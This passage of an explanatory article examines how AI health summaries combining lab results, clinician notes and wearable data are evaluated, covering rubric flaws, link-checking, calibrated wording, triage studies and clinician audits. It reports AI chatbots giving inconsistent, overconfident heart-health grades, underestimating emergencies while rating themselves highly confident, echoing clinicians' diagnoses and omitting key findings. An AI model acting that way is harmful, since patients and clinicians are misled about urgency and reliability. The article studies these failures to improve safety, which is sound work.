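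The blinding may also have been imperfect. The agent had to follow a fixed template that ended with a list of links, so its summaries may have been easy to recognise after a few pairs. In a separate test with ordinary users, the researchers put all answers into a standard format to reduce this problem, but they do not mention doing so in the clinicians' test.

### What the models received

The main text and the appendix describe the lab data differently. According to the main text, the researchers converted participants' lab results into PDFs as input for the models. In the appendix, the prompt instead contains the blood values as "a simple string" of text. The researchers may have extracted the text from the PDFs first, or the PDFs may have been mainly for clinicians to consult. If the appendix is right, the models did not have to handle shifted columns or faint decimal points, so the accuracy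 figures don't include the effect of misread pages.

The wearable data was also much simpler than a real record. For each measure, the models received the average, median and standard deviation over the 90 days before the blood test. If the invented patient's heart rate had been exactly 71 on the first 60 days and 58 on the last 30, her record would have become:

- mean 66.7 beats per minute
- median 71
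- standard deviation 6.1

The gap between the mean and the median suggests that her heart rate was much lower on some days than on the rest, but the three numbers don't show the order of the days. A model with this input and her full medication history could guess that metoprolol had affected her heart rate, but couldn't check whether the timing fit.

The participants' background information came from a questionnaire rather than years of clinicians' notes, so the study tested links between general levels, such as low activity and high blood sugar. It did not test whether a model can match a dated event in a note to a sudden change in watch data, as the metoprolol link requires.

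Gemini 2.0 is also several generations old. Current models would probably make more connections without special instructions, but these results don't show how many of those connections would be correct.

### Whether the rubric would catch a false link

On the rubric's question about connections, a summary gets a "yes" if it mentions and connects data from different sources, and a "no" if it uses only one source or lists several without connecting them. Neither description requires the connection to be correct, so the 79.4% is best read as how often clinicians found a link, whether or not it was correct.

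The rubric's sample answer illustrates the problem. It recommends exercise, including resistance training, to a sedentary person whose HbA1c and fasting glucose are above recommended levels. That may be good advice for that person. But for the invented patient, a model following the same pattern might write: "Your HbA1c is 6.4% and your daily steps have fallen to 5,100. More exercise would help to bring your blood sugar down."

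Both numbers are correct, and the sentence links a blood test result with watch data, so it would get a "yes". Yet iron deficiency may have raised her HbA1c, and anaemia may be why she is walking less. She also has unexplained palpitations, so a doctor would want to examine her before recommending harder exercise.

A clinician could catch the mistake when answering other questions. They might mark the advice as unjustified, or decide that a summary about exercise had ignored the most important finding. The accuracy question is less likely to help, since its instructions concern whether each value has the right test name and range. In every case, the clinician has to notice the iron deficiency and think through its effects, even though the summary reads well and its figures are correct.

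There is some evidence that the agent's extra links were not mostly bad. If they had often led to poor advice, the share of summaries with justified next steps should have been lower for the agent than for Gemini, but it was 87.3% for the agent and 86.0% for Gemini. With 150 ratings per system, the comparison could have missed a small decline. Explanations that were wrong but harmless would not affect this score.

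A better scoring method would have clinicians write down the links they expect before they read the summary, and then judge each link it makes. This gives two figures:

Link recall = expected links that the summary makes ÷ all expected links

Link precision = links in the summary that the record supports ÷ all links in the summary

Suppose the clinicians expect five links for the invented patient. The summary correctly connects metoprolol with her heart rate, but also attributes her HbA1c to inactivity and states that ibuprofen caused her anaemia. Its recall is one in five, or 20%, and its precision is one in three, or 33%. The same summary would get a "yes" on the question that Heydari and colleagues used.

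### Harm and the reported 17%

Clinicians used the rubric to rate the worst harm that could result if the user believed the summary and acted on it, and then how likely that harm was. They rated severity as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild harm could need treatment but not a hospital stay, while severe harm meant permanent injury or death.

The paper describes the agent's safety profile as "highly favorable" and presents the ratings in two charts. Its tables of statistical tests cover accuracy, usefulness and preference, but not harm. The clinicians' favourable view is encouraging, but they judged summaries for only 30 people with common health profiles. A sample like this could easily miss a rare but dangerous mistake.

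In October 2026, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported a less reassuring figure from a study in Nature, which found safety gaps in 17% of summaries. The study is apparently the journal version of this research. If the figure refers to the same 30 participants, 17% would be about five summaries. It could instead be a share of the clinicians' individual ratings, in which case a single cautious clinician could account for most of it.

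The definition of a gap matters just as much. Seventeen percent would be alarming if it meant moderate or severe harm, but less so if it included any summary that might cause brief worry. Either way, the figure is not an error rate for cross-modal links, because a summary can be unsafe for many other reasons, such as leaving out a dangerous result.

### Summaries built on predictions

Narayanswamy and colleagues tested whether predictions from their sensor model, SensorFM, improve summaries. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three summaries for each of 31 real people, all based on age, other demographic details and daily wearable measures. One summary used only this information, another also used SensorFM's predictions, and the third also used the person's actual health status.

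Four clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which version they were reading. They scored each one on harm, context, personalisation, relevance and whether its claims were justifiable, giving 1,860 ratings in total. Summaries with predictions scored significantly better on all five than those with wearable data alone.

Summaries based on predictions did not differ significantly from those based on the person's actual health status (p = 0.396). Narayanswamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictions are about as useful as the real information. That may be right, but the clinicians worked from limited information and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so they may not have been able to tell when a prediction was wrong. If so, a summary based on a wrong prediction would look as sensible to them as one based on the person's actual status.

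Thirty-one people might be too few to detect a real difference between the two versions. To show that predictions are good enough, the researchers would need to set in advance the largest loss in quality they would accept, then test whether the actual loss is smaller.

Cross-modal links can also mislead when one of the findings is a prediction. For example, a summary might state that a patient's low step count fits her predicted insulin resistance, even though SensorFM calculated that prediction from the same watch data. The step count may have contributed to the prediction it appears to confirm.

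Some predictions may depend little on the watch data. On 6 of 30 tasks, SensorFM did not beat a simple model that used only demographic details. Narayanswamy and colleagues list insulin resistance among the conditions that such details already predict well, so a summary that presents it as a finding from a patient's watch could partly be restating the patient's age and weight.

### Checking a link before it enters the summary

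Software can draft the links and do part of the checking, but each link needs to pass three tests before it goes into the text.

The first thing to check when linking findings is their dates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* that medical records and wearable data describe time in very different ways. A watch measures almost continuously, whereas a medical record gains an entry only when a patient visits or a clinician orders a test or makes a decision. A result is therefore often dated long after the problem began.

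For this reason, each event needs a range of possible dates, so that software can reject any link in which the supposed cause clearly came after the effect. The patient started metoprolol on 30 August, and her heart rate changed the same day. But her haemoglobin fell between January and September, and her iron probably began to fall before the drop in haemoglobin was obvious. A summary that put the start of her anaemia in September would make it look as though the palpitations came first.

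Matching dates are weaker evidence than they seem, especially in a busy record. Suppose a patient has 10 unrelated medical events scattered at random over 90 days, and her heart rate changes on a random day. The chance that at least one event falls within three days of the change is:

1 − (1 − 7/90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

More than half of such records would contain an event that seems to explain the change, even though none of the events had any effect. With only one event, the chance that it falls on the exact day of the change is 1 in 90. The metoprolol link is convincing because the dates match exactly, the record is short and the drug is known to slow the heart.

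The second test is to list rival explanations. In one evaluation, Heydari and colleagues gave their agent 1,511 symptom descriptions that people had written themselves, and compared its suggestions with the diagnoses those people reported receiving. The agent's first suggestion was right in 46.1% of cases, and the right answer was among its first five in 75.6% and its first ten in 84.5%. A language model did the marking, so the exact figures may be off, but a summary that printed only the first suggestion would have been wrong more often than right.

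The list of explanations should always include a measurement problem, such as a new watch or missing days. For each explanation, the software works out what else should be true and searches the record for it. If fitness had slowed the patient's heart, her activity should probably have risen before 30 August. If a new watch were responsible, the device history should show a change around that date. An explanation that the available data can neither confirm nor rule out stays on the list as a possibility.

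For the third test, the link must have evidence from both sources. The software should store the exact entry from each one, along with the medical reason for connecting them:

| Part of the link | Metoprolol and heart rate | Better fitness and heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one source | Clinician's note: metoprolol started on 30 August | None: no note or test reports better fitness |
| Evidence from the other | Watch: average of 71 before that day, 58 from then on | The same watch data |
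| Medical reason | Beta blockers slow the heart within hours | Training slows the heart over weeks or months |
| Evidence against | None in the record | Sudden change, and fewer steps |
| Decision | Include | Leave out |

The two entries in a link must be independent. A prediction from the watch doesn't count as a second source for the watch's own data, nor does a sentence copied into a later note count as a second source for the original. Ordinary code can check that both entries exist, are independent and have dates in a possible order. Judging the medical reason for the link takes a clinician or a trusted reference, because a model that made up the connection may also make up a reason for it. If a link fails any of these tests, the summary can still report the two facts separately.

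These tests catch false links but not missing ones, so the software also needs to search for links it has missed. For every new drug, it should check the watch data for changes in the measures the drug is known to affect. For every abnormal blood result, it should search the notes for symptoms the result could explain. In the patient's record, a search that starts from her September haemoglobin would find the palpitations in the 30 August note. The clinician who prescribed metoprolol that day did not yet have the blood test, so the summary may be the first place where anyone sees the palpitations and the haemoglobin result together.

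## Wording findings with the right confidence and urgency

Once software has linked the patient's palpitations to her low haemoglobin, the summary has to describe the link for her. The wording depends on whether the claim is true, how sure anyone can be of it, and how soon she should act. A finding can be certain but harmless, or doubtful but urgent.

| Claim | Is it true? | How sure? | How soon should she act? |
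|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin fell from 12.8 to 9.8 g/dL | Yes | Very sure | Contact her doctor this week |
| Gut bleeding caused the iron deficiency | Unknown | Possible | This week, because waiting for proof could delay a cancer diagnosis |
| Metoprolol slowed her heart | Probably | Fairly sure | No action if she feels well on it |
| An HbA1c of 6.4% means she is close to diabetes | Unknown, though the figure is right | Unsure | Ask about a fasting glucose test at the same visit |

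Gut bleeding is the hardest of these to word. A model instructed to avoid unproven claims might leave it out, but she needs an appointment because the cause is unknown.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm frightens people and sends them to appointments they don't need, while false reassurance can keep someone at home as a treatable illness gets worse. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, argue that underestimating urgency is worse because it can injure a patient directly, whereas overestimating it more often wastes care. That seems right for a single answer, but people will probably learn to ignore a tool that warns everyone, even when its warnings are correct.

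A chatbot's wording matters most when someone is deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on where to seek care, cites a KFF finding that 41% of people who use AI for health do so largely to look things up before making that decision.

*ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* reports a survey by The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity. Of the women who had asked AI tools about gynaecological symptoms, 24% felt reassured that they didn't need to worry and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor. The survey can't show how many of the reassured women had something wrong with them. Only 9% of women with gynaecological problems had used AI for them, so the percentages may come from a small group.

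eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* describes a lawsuit in Florida in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The suit concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT, and its claims are still only allegations.

### Geoffrey Fowler's F

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist, tried the waitlist version of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and described the results in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer. He connected ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity, and advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, it gave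 him an F.

When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT apologised and described it as a blunt reading of device data alone. It offered to give a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D.

Fowler's doctor told him that he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who generally favours AI in medicine, called the chatbot's analysis "baseless".

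ChatGPT had access to Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its negative assessment on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which is a poor guide to one person's fitness. It also emphasised heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main factor. When Fowler asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, it showed big swings each time he had switched to a new watch, which ChatGPT had treated as changes in his health. The "notable increase" in its first answer may have come from the same mistake.

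When Fowler repeated the question, his grade moved between F and B across conversations. ChatGPT lost track of his age, gender and some recent vital signs, and sometimes left his recent blood tests out of the analysis.

Anthropic's Claude gave Fowler a C, and grades between C and B− when he repeated the question. It graded his VO2 max D+ without expressing enough uncertainty about the estimate. Fowler's doctor ordered another blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested checking.

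OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and promised more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs naturally vary and that Claude can give only general context for health data. Apple, which had not worked directly with either company on these products, said that its VO2 max estimates are validated and that it keeps improving its heart-rate measurements.

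There is no agreed definition of a letter grade for heart health, so a model has to decide what to count and how much each item matters. Suppose a model scores someone's VO2 max at 40 out of 100 and everything else at 90. If *w* is the share of the grade that depends on VO2 max, then:

Overall score = 90 − 50*w*

On a common American scale, where anything below 60 is an F and a B starts at 80, the same person gets an F if VO2 max counts for more than 60% of the grade and a B if it counts for 20% or less. That is a large change in weighting, so weighting the data "slightly differently," as OpenAI put it, doesn't fully explain a swing from F to B. Leaving out the blood tests in some conversations is a more likely cause.

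### What one person's test can show

Fowler's test can't show how often ChatGPT gives unstable grades, or whether it would do so with other people's data. But one person's data is enough to show that instability happens, regardless of the doctors' opinions, because an F and a B can't both be right for the same data.

Fowler's evidence that the chatbots missed something is weaker. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* asks whether the lipoprotein(a) test was necessary, since his doctor already considered him low-risk. If the doctor ordered it mainly out of caution, the chatbots made at most a minor mistake by leaving it out.

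The same article reports a much better experience from that week. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, described how her 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, used ChatGPT Health. Morgan has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease, and a trial of a new cell therapy had rejected her because her records listed ulcerative colitis. She uploaded her records and asked for another trial. ChatGPT suggested the same one because it concluded that she had a milder form of colitis, which the trial did not exclude. It also found an old tonsil biopsy report that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. Gleason believes no one had noticed this during the 15 months it took to get a diagnosis.

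MedCity News doesn't report whether a doctor confirmed the new reading of her colitis or whether the trial accepted her. If the account is right, though, the benefit was far greater than Fowler's fright.

The two stories conflict less than the article's title implies. ChatGPT pointed Morgan to statements in her records, which a doctor can check by opening the biopsy report. Fowler asked for a judgement that has no agreed scale and that he couldn't compare with anything in his record. He too liked ChatGPT for narrower tasks, such as plotting his data and showing how his activity changed after he had children.

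Individual complaints continued after January. Tom's Guide published *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* on 24 July, the day after the wider US launch.

### Later tests of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports encouraging results for newer models. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to representative health conversations. Other physicians then compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the model missed warning signs or a needed referral less often.

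OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate. By its count, people and ChatGPT exchange billions of health messages a week. If one billion of those are answers, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million flagged answers a week.

None of these figures covers summaries of connected records. OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively with connected health data before the July launch, but its announcement includes no scores from those tests.

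Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3, each three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API, which lets researchers submit questions automatically. In August they repeated this with Health in ChatGPT, which switched on for 42 of the questions. The other eight were about someone else's health.

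Two answers to the same question through the same route shared only about 65% of the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that either of them added. Changing the route made little further difference to this content or to the level of care the answers named, but it changed the tone more. Phrases such as "I can't", marking the model's limits, appeared in 10% of answers through the API and in 0.8% (one of 126) in Health in ChatGPT. A study that used only the API could therefore make ChatGPT look more cautious than it is in the product people use.

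Pu and colleagues did not connect any medical records or grade the answers for correctness. They argue that regulators should require companies to give researchers automated access to the consumer version, because nobody outside the companies can currently test at scale how it uses connected records.

### Tests of triage advice

The most alarming figures on ChatGPT Health's triage, its judgment of how urgently someone needs care, come from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested it on written cases in January and published the results in Nature Medicine. *CARE-Bench* reports that in this test ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent.

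Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute the first figure. The original test made the model choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, presented both in that format and as ordinary patient messages.

In one asthma emergency, the answer format strongly affected some models' recommendations. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick one of four letters, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models correctly chose emergency care in all 25 attempts with either format.

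This is strong evidence that the 51.6% doesn't reliably estimate what happens in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that triage is safe. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 70.1%, so about three in ten ordinary answers still recommended the wrong level of care. On the original study's prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the asthma emergency in 7 of 16 versions and a diabetic emergency in 9 of 16. Language models judged the free-text answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia.

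In July, Xiao and colleagues asked three newer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, using the chatbots' ordinary websites. They asked each question twice, in separate conversations several days apart. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
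| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Major safety errors | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Urgency too low, all questions | 4.7 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Urgency too low, 50 high-risk questions | 8.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Clinically consistent when asked again | 94.0 | 89.3 | 84.7 |

ChatGPT underestimated 4 of the 50 emergencies, far fewer than the January result would suggest. The physicians accepted its advice on urgency in 84% of the high-risk cases. In another 8%, they neither accepted it nor counted it as too relaxed, so the true number of unsafe answers may be a little higher. A third of the questions concerned emergencies, a much higher share than in everyday use, and none involved a user's own records.

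Earlier triage tools also made both kinds of error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and overestimated it in 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious injury due to the advice, but people don't always follow it. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

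A model's own confidence rating doesn't reliably warn of these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots missed. Newer models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 gave lower confidence when they badly underestimated an emergency. A low rating from one of these models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a high rating shouldn't make the summary sound more certain.

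### Harm from what the advice leaves out

Careful wording can't help if the summary leaves a finding out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm could result from following a model's medical advice exactly as written. The latest version of the benchmark starts from 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, with identifying details changed. It also includes 1,000 variants of these questions, which add or alter details that shouldn't affect the advice.

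Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. Recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one counted as an error. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

Advice from 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst model was better than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

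The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, since the grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up. Such strict grading is reasonable for a summary that a patient reads alone. A specialist's colleague may understand that low ferritin calls for a search for bleeding, but a patient needs to see this stated in the summary.

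The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians. Physicians with AI help wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations the AI gave them. Adding all of the AI's suggestions would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the AI achieved. The cases came from outpatient consultations between doctors, so these harm rates don't carry over directly to health summaries for patients.

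### Measuring overconfident wording

Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, tested whether instructions can make a model's summaries match the certainty of the data. They distinguish five kinds of drift, meaning ways in which a summary can move away from its record:

- **Unsupported claims:** the summary reports high heart-rate variability when the record has only temperature.
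- **Overconfidence:** "your cycle is irregular" replaces "your cycle may be irregular".
- **Unsupported diagnosis:** mild cramps become a suggestion of endometriosis.
- **Omission:** the summary drops a relevant finding or the doubt attached to it.
- **Wrong urgency:** the summary calls an ambiguous change "completely normal", or makes it sound alarming.

Software generated 500 semi-synthetic records, each covering one day, using published patterns of the menstrual cycle. Each record had a confidence score and could include sleep, resting heart rate, temperature trend and symptoms. Some fields were missing, as they would be for a user with a simple tracker. Three models summarised every record in three ways, producing 4,500 summaries: with a basic prompt, with instructions to stay close to the evidence and preserve uncertainty, and with those instructions plus plain-language definitions of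 medical terms.

For each summary, the measure of overconfidence is:

Overconfidence = claims worded as definite ÷ claims that need caution

A claim needs caution if it contains a word such as "phase", "trend" or "normal" and its record either has a confidence score below 0.60 or is missing at least one field. A claim is definite if it has no hedge, such as "may" or "likely". The score is the share of claims needing caution that are definite, so a summary that hedges three of four such claims scores 0.25. A summary with no claims that need caution scores 0.

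The table gives the averages for the three models together.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Instructions | Instructions and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Overconfidence | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.248 |
| Unsupported diagnosis | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Omission | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Alarming tone (0 reassuring, 1 alarming) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.186 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

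Even with the definitions, overconfidence fell by only about 16% overall, though it fell for all three models. The average number of claims that needed caution rose from 1.17 to 2.70 per summary. If the rates applied evenly, the average summary would have gone from about 0.35 overconfident claims to 0.67, because the summaries had become longer and made more claims.

The summaries also became harder to read, by more than two school grades. *CARE-Bench* cites an older survey in which 36% of US adults had basic or lower health literacy, so the harder text could hurt some readers more than the extra hedges help them. The definitions may hurt readability less than the grades suggest, since the formula counts a long medical term as difficult even when the summary explains it.

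No clinician checked whether these scores match real problems. A model could get a perfect overconfidence score of 0 by putting "may" in every sentence, even if its summary was inaccurate. In one sample summary, the model wrote that a confidence score of 0.86 "suggests" fairly reliable data, which is hedged but would mean little to most people. A single language model assigned the tone score, which measures how alarming the text sounds, not whether alarm is justified. The three summarising models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini, are well behind the newest ones. Ayadi and colleagues present the results as a test of consistency with the record, not of clinical safety.

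### Matching words to evidence

Good wording is calibrated, meaning that claims are right about as often as their wording implies. If "very likely" is supposed to mean right at least 90% of the time, but clinicians confirm only 70 of 100 claims worded that way, the wording is overconfident. The wording is too cautious if they confirm all of 100 claims that use "may".

Few people agree on what percentage "likely" stands for, so a system needs a short list of phrases with fixed meanings. One possible list for the invented patient is:

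| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A value in a lab report | "Your haemoglobin was 9.8 g/dL" |
| A calculation from enough days of data | "Your resting heart rate averaged 58" |
| A known effect, matching dates and no good rival explanation | "Metoprolol very likely slowed your heart" |
| A known effect with other explanations open | "Anaemia may have caused your palpitations, but your records don't rule out other causes" |
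| A rough estimate from a device | "Your watch estimates this, and the estimate can be well off" |
| Nothing in the record | "Your records don't show why your iron is low" |

A useful hedge gives the reason for the doubt. "Low iron can distort your HbA1c, so ask about a fasting glucose test" tells the patient why the result may be wrong and what to do next, whereas "Your HbA1c may be inaccurate" does neither.

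### Rewriting one sentence

A model might write this about the patient: "Your resting heart rate of 58 shows that your heart is coping well with your mild anaemia." This smooth, reassuring wording could easily lead a reader to decide that the blood test can wait.

1. **Correct the facts.** The heart rate is right, but "mild" is wrong. The World Health Organization classes a haemoglobin of 9.8 g/dL as moderate anaemia in a woman who isn't pregnant. The sentence becomes: "Your resting heart rate averaged 58 in September, and your blood test shows moderate anaemia."

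2. **Remove the unsupported conclusion.** Metoprolol makes her heart rate a poor guide to her anaemia, and the summary should tell her so: "Metoprolol very likely slowed your heart, so a low heart rate doesn't mean the anaemia is harmless."

3. **Add what is missing.** The original leaves out the fall since January, the very low iron and the unknown cause: "Your haemoglobin has fallen from 12.8 to 9.8 since January. Your iron is very low, and your records don't show why."

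4. **State how soon to act.** "Talk to your doctor" is too vague, because she could wait for her next routine visit. She needs a time limit and a list of symptoms that would make it an emergency.

5. **Put the action first and shorten the rest.** The finished text would be:

"Please contact your doctor this week about your September blood test, even if you feel well. Your haemoglobin has fallen from 12.8 to 9.8 since January, and your iron is very low. Your records don't show why. Slow bleeding in the gut is one possible cause, and your doctor can check for it. Your lower heart rate is very likely due to metoprolol, so it doesn't mean the anaemia is harmless. Don't stop metoprolol without medical advice. Get emergency help if you faint, have chest pain, struggle to breathe, or pass black or bloody stools."

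This is much longer than the original sentence, but most of the added words give her useful information. Only the two explanations are hedged, not the numbers or the request to call the doctor.

### Checks on confidence and urgency

The software can check for the problem that Fowler found simply by generating the summary several times from the same data, in fresh conversations, and comparing the facts, explanations and urgency. A difference in urgency matters, such as "this week" in one version and "at your next check-up" in another, but a difference in phrasing alone doesn't.

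A handful of runs can miss a rare failure. If a model omits the anaemia in a proportion *p* of its summaries, the chance of seeing at least one omission in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an omission rate of 10%, five runs would reveal the problem 41% of the time and 20 runs 88% of the time. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove the summaries are right, because a model can misread a change of watch the same way every time. Combining models from different companies can partly remedy this. In NOHARM, teams that did so performed better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, provided a strong model did the final review.

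The second check is that each claim includes its evidence. The summary should give the dates, number of days and device history behind a trend, and name the method behind an overall judgement. If a user asks for a heart health grade, the software can use an established risk calculator based on factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and ask for any missing values. If no such method fits the question, the software should decline to give a grade and report the individual findings.

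The most urgent findings shouldn't depend on the model's choice of words at all. Ordinary code can compare the extracted values with rules that clinicians have written in advance, and insert a fixed message when a rule applies. Clinicians would need to set the actual limits, but the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Fixed message |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 7 g/dL | Get medical care today |
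| Haemoglobin down by at least 2 g/dL since the last test, with low ferritin | Contact your doctor this week |
| Anaemia, and the user reports fainting, chest pain or black stools | Get emergency help now |

The second rule applies to the patient whose haemoglobin fell by 3.0 g/dL. The model can raise the urgency if it finds another reason for concern, but it shouldn't be able to lower the urgency or move the message to the end. It should both choose a category and explain its advice in its own words, because the asthma test shows that the two can disagree. When they do, the software should show the more urgent version until a person has checked.

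Rules also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 summaries contain an urgent finding, and the rules flag 95 of them, along with 3% of the other 9,900 summaries. That makes 297 false alarms, so about three in four alerts would be wrong. That rate may be acceptable when the message is to call a doctor this week, but not when it sends people to an emergency department. Before giving its strongest messages, the software should show the user the original line of the lab report and ask whether the number matches, because a misplaced decimal point could also trigger the first rule.

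## How a clinician audits one summary

Fixed rules catch only the problems someone anticipated, so a clinician who wants to act on a summary still has to compare it with the record. US policy already relies on clinician review. According to Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026), the agency that runs Medicare updated its guidance on annual wellness visits in November 2026 to let AI pull histories from the record and reconcile drug lists, provided the clinician reviews the results.

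A full audit has seven steps:

1. Read the sources and list the findings that a summary must contain.
2. Check every number, date and drug in the summary.
3. Compare the summary with the list and look for omissions.
4. Test each cross-modal link.
5. Judge whether the wording fits the evidence.
6. Grade the harm that each error could cause.
7. Accept, correct or reject the summary.

### Reading the sources first

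Before opening the summary, the clinician reads the newest lab report, the latest note and the drug list, compares the lab values with earlier ones, and lists the main findings. For the invented patient, her list would include the fall in haemoglobin from 12.8 to 9.8 g/dL, the ferritin of 6, the palpitations and the new metoprolol prescription. If a finding is urgent, she acts on it before auditing the summary.

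This order is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's advice. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six written cases. Those who could consult accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower. This may understate the effect of reading bad advice, because only about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

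Everyone in the same trial had AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless concludes from it that the training made no difference.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

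According to Seugling, a late-2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Bihorac describes what is apparently the same paper, a review in which W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI and that developers build this step into their software.

A clinician who reads an AI summary before the record can miss more than she would by reading the record alone. Suppose she misses the anaemia 10% of the time when she reads the record alone, and the model leaves it out of 20% of its summaries. Assume she always notices it when the summary mentions it. If the two failures are independent, both miss it in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. But she may search the record less carefully after reading a smooth summary. If she misses the anaemia in 60% of the cases where the summary omits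 it, she misses it in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of all cases, compared with 10% without a summary. With these numbers, the summary increases missed anaemia if she fails to catch more than half of its omissions.

Direct tests of having physicians give their judgment first are less encouraging. In a trial Bihorac describes, 70 US physicians had average reasoning scores of 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Noting their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

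The 70-physician trial also suggests that the model can copy the clinician's diagnoses. When the model had seen the physician's three diagnoses, it included all of them in 48% of the exchanges analysed, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician who wants an independent summary shouldn't tell the model what she suspects.

These experiments all measured diagnosis or interpretation, whereas an audit has the narrower purpose of checking a summary. Reading the source records before the summary may do little for a clinician's diagnostic skill, but it leaves her with a written list to compare with the summary. Without that list, she has to rely on memory to notice what the summary omits.

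### Checking what the summary states

Reading a summary to see whether it sounds right is a poor check. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated encounters, and experienced doctors might do better, but the results are a good reason to check summaries line by line.

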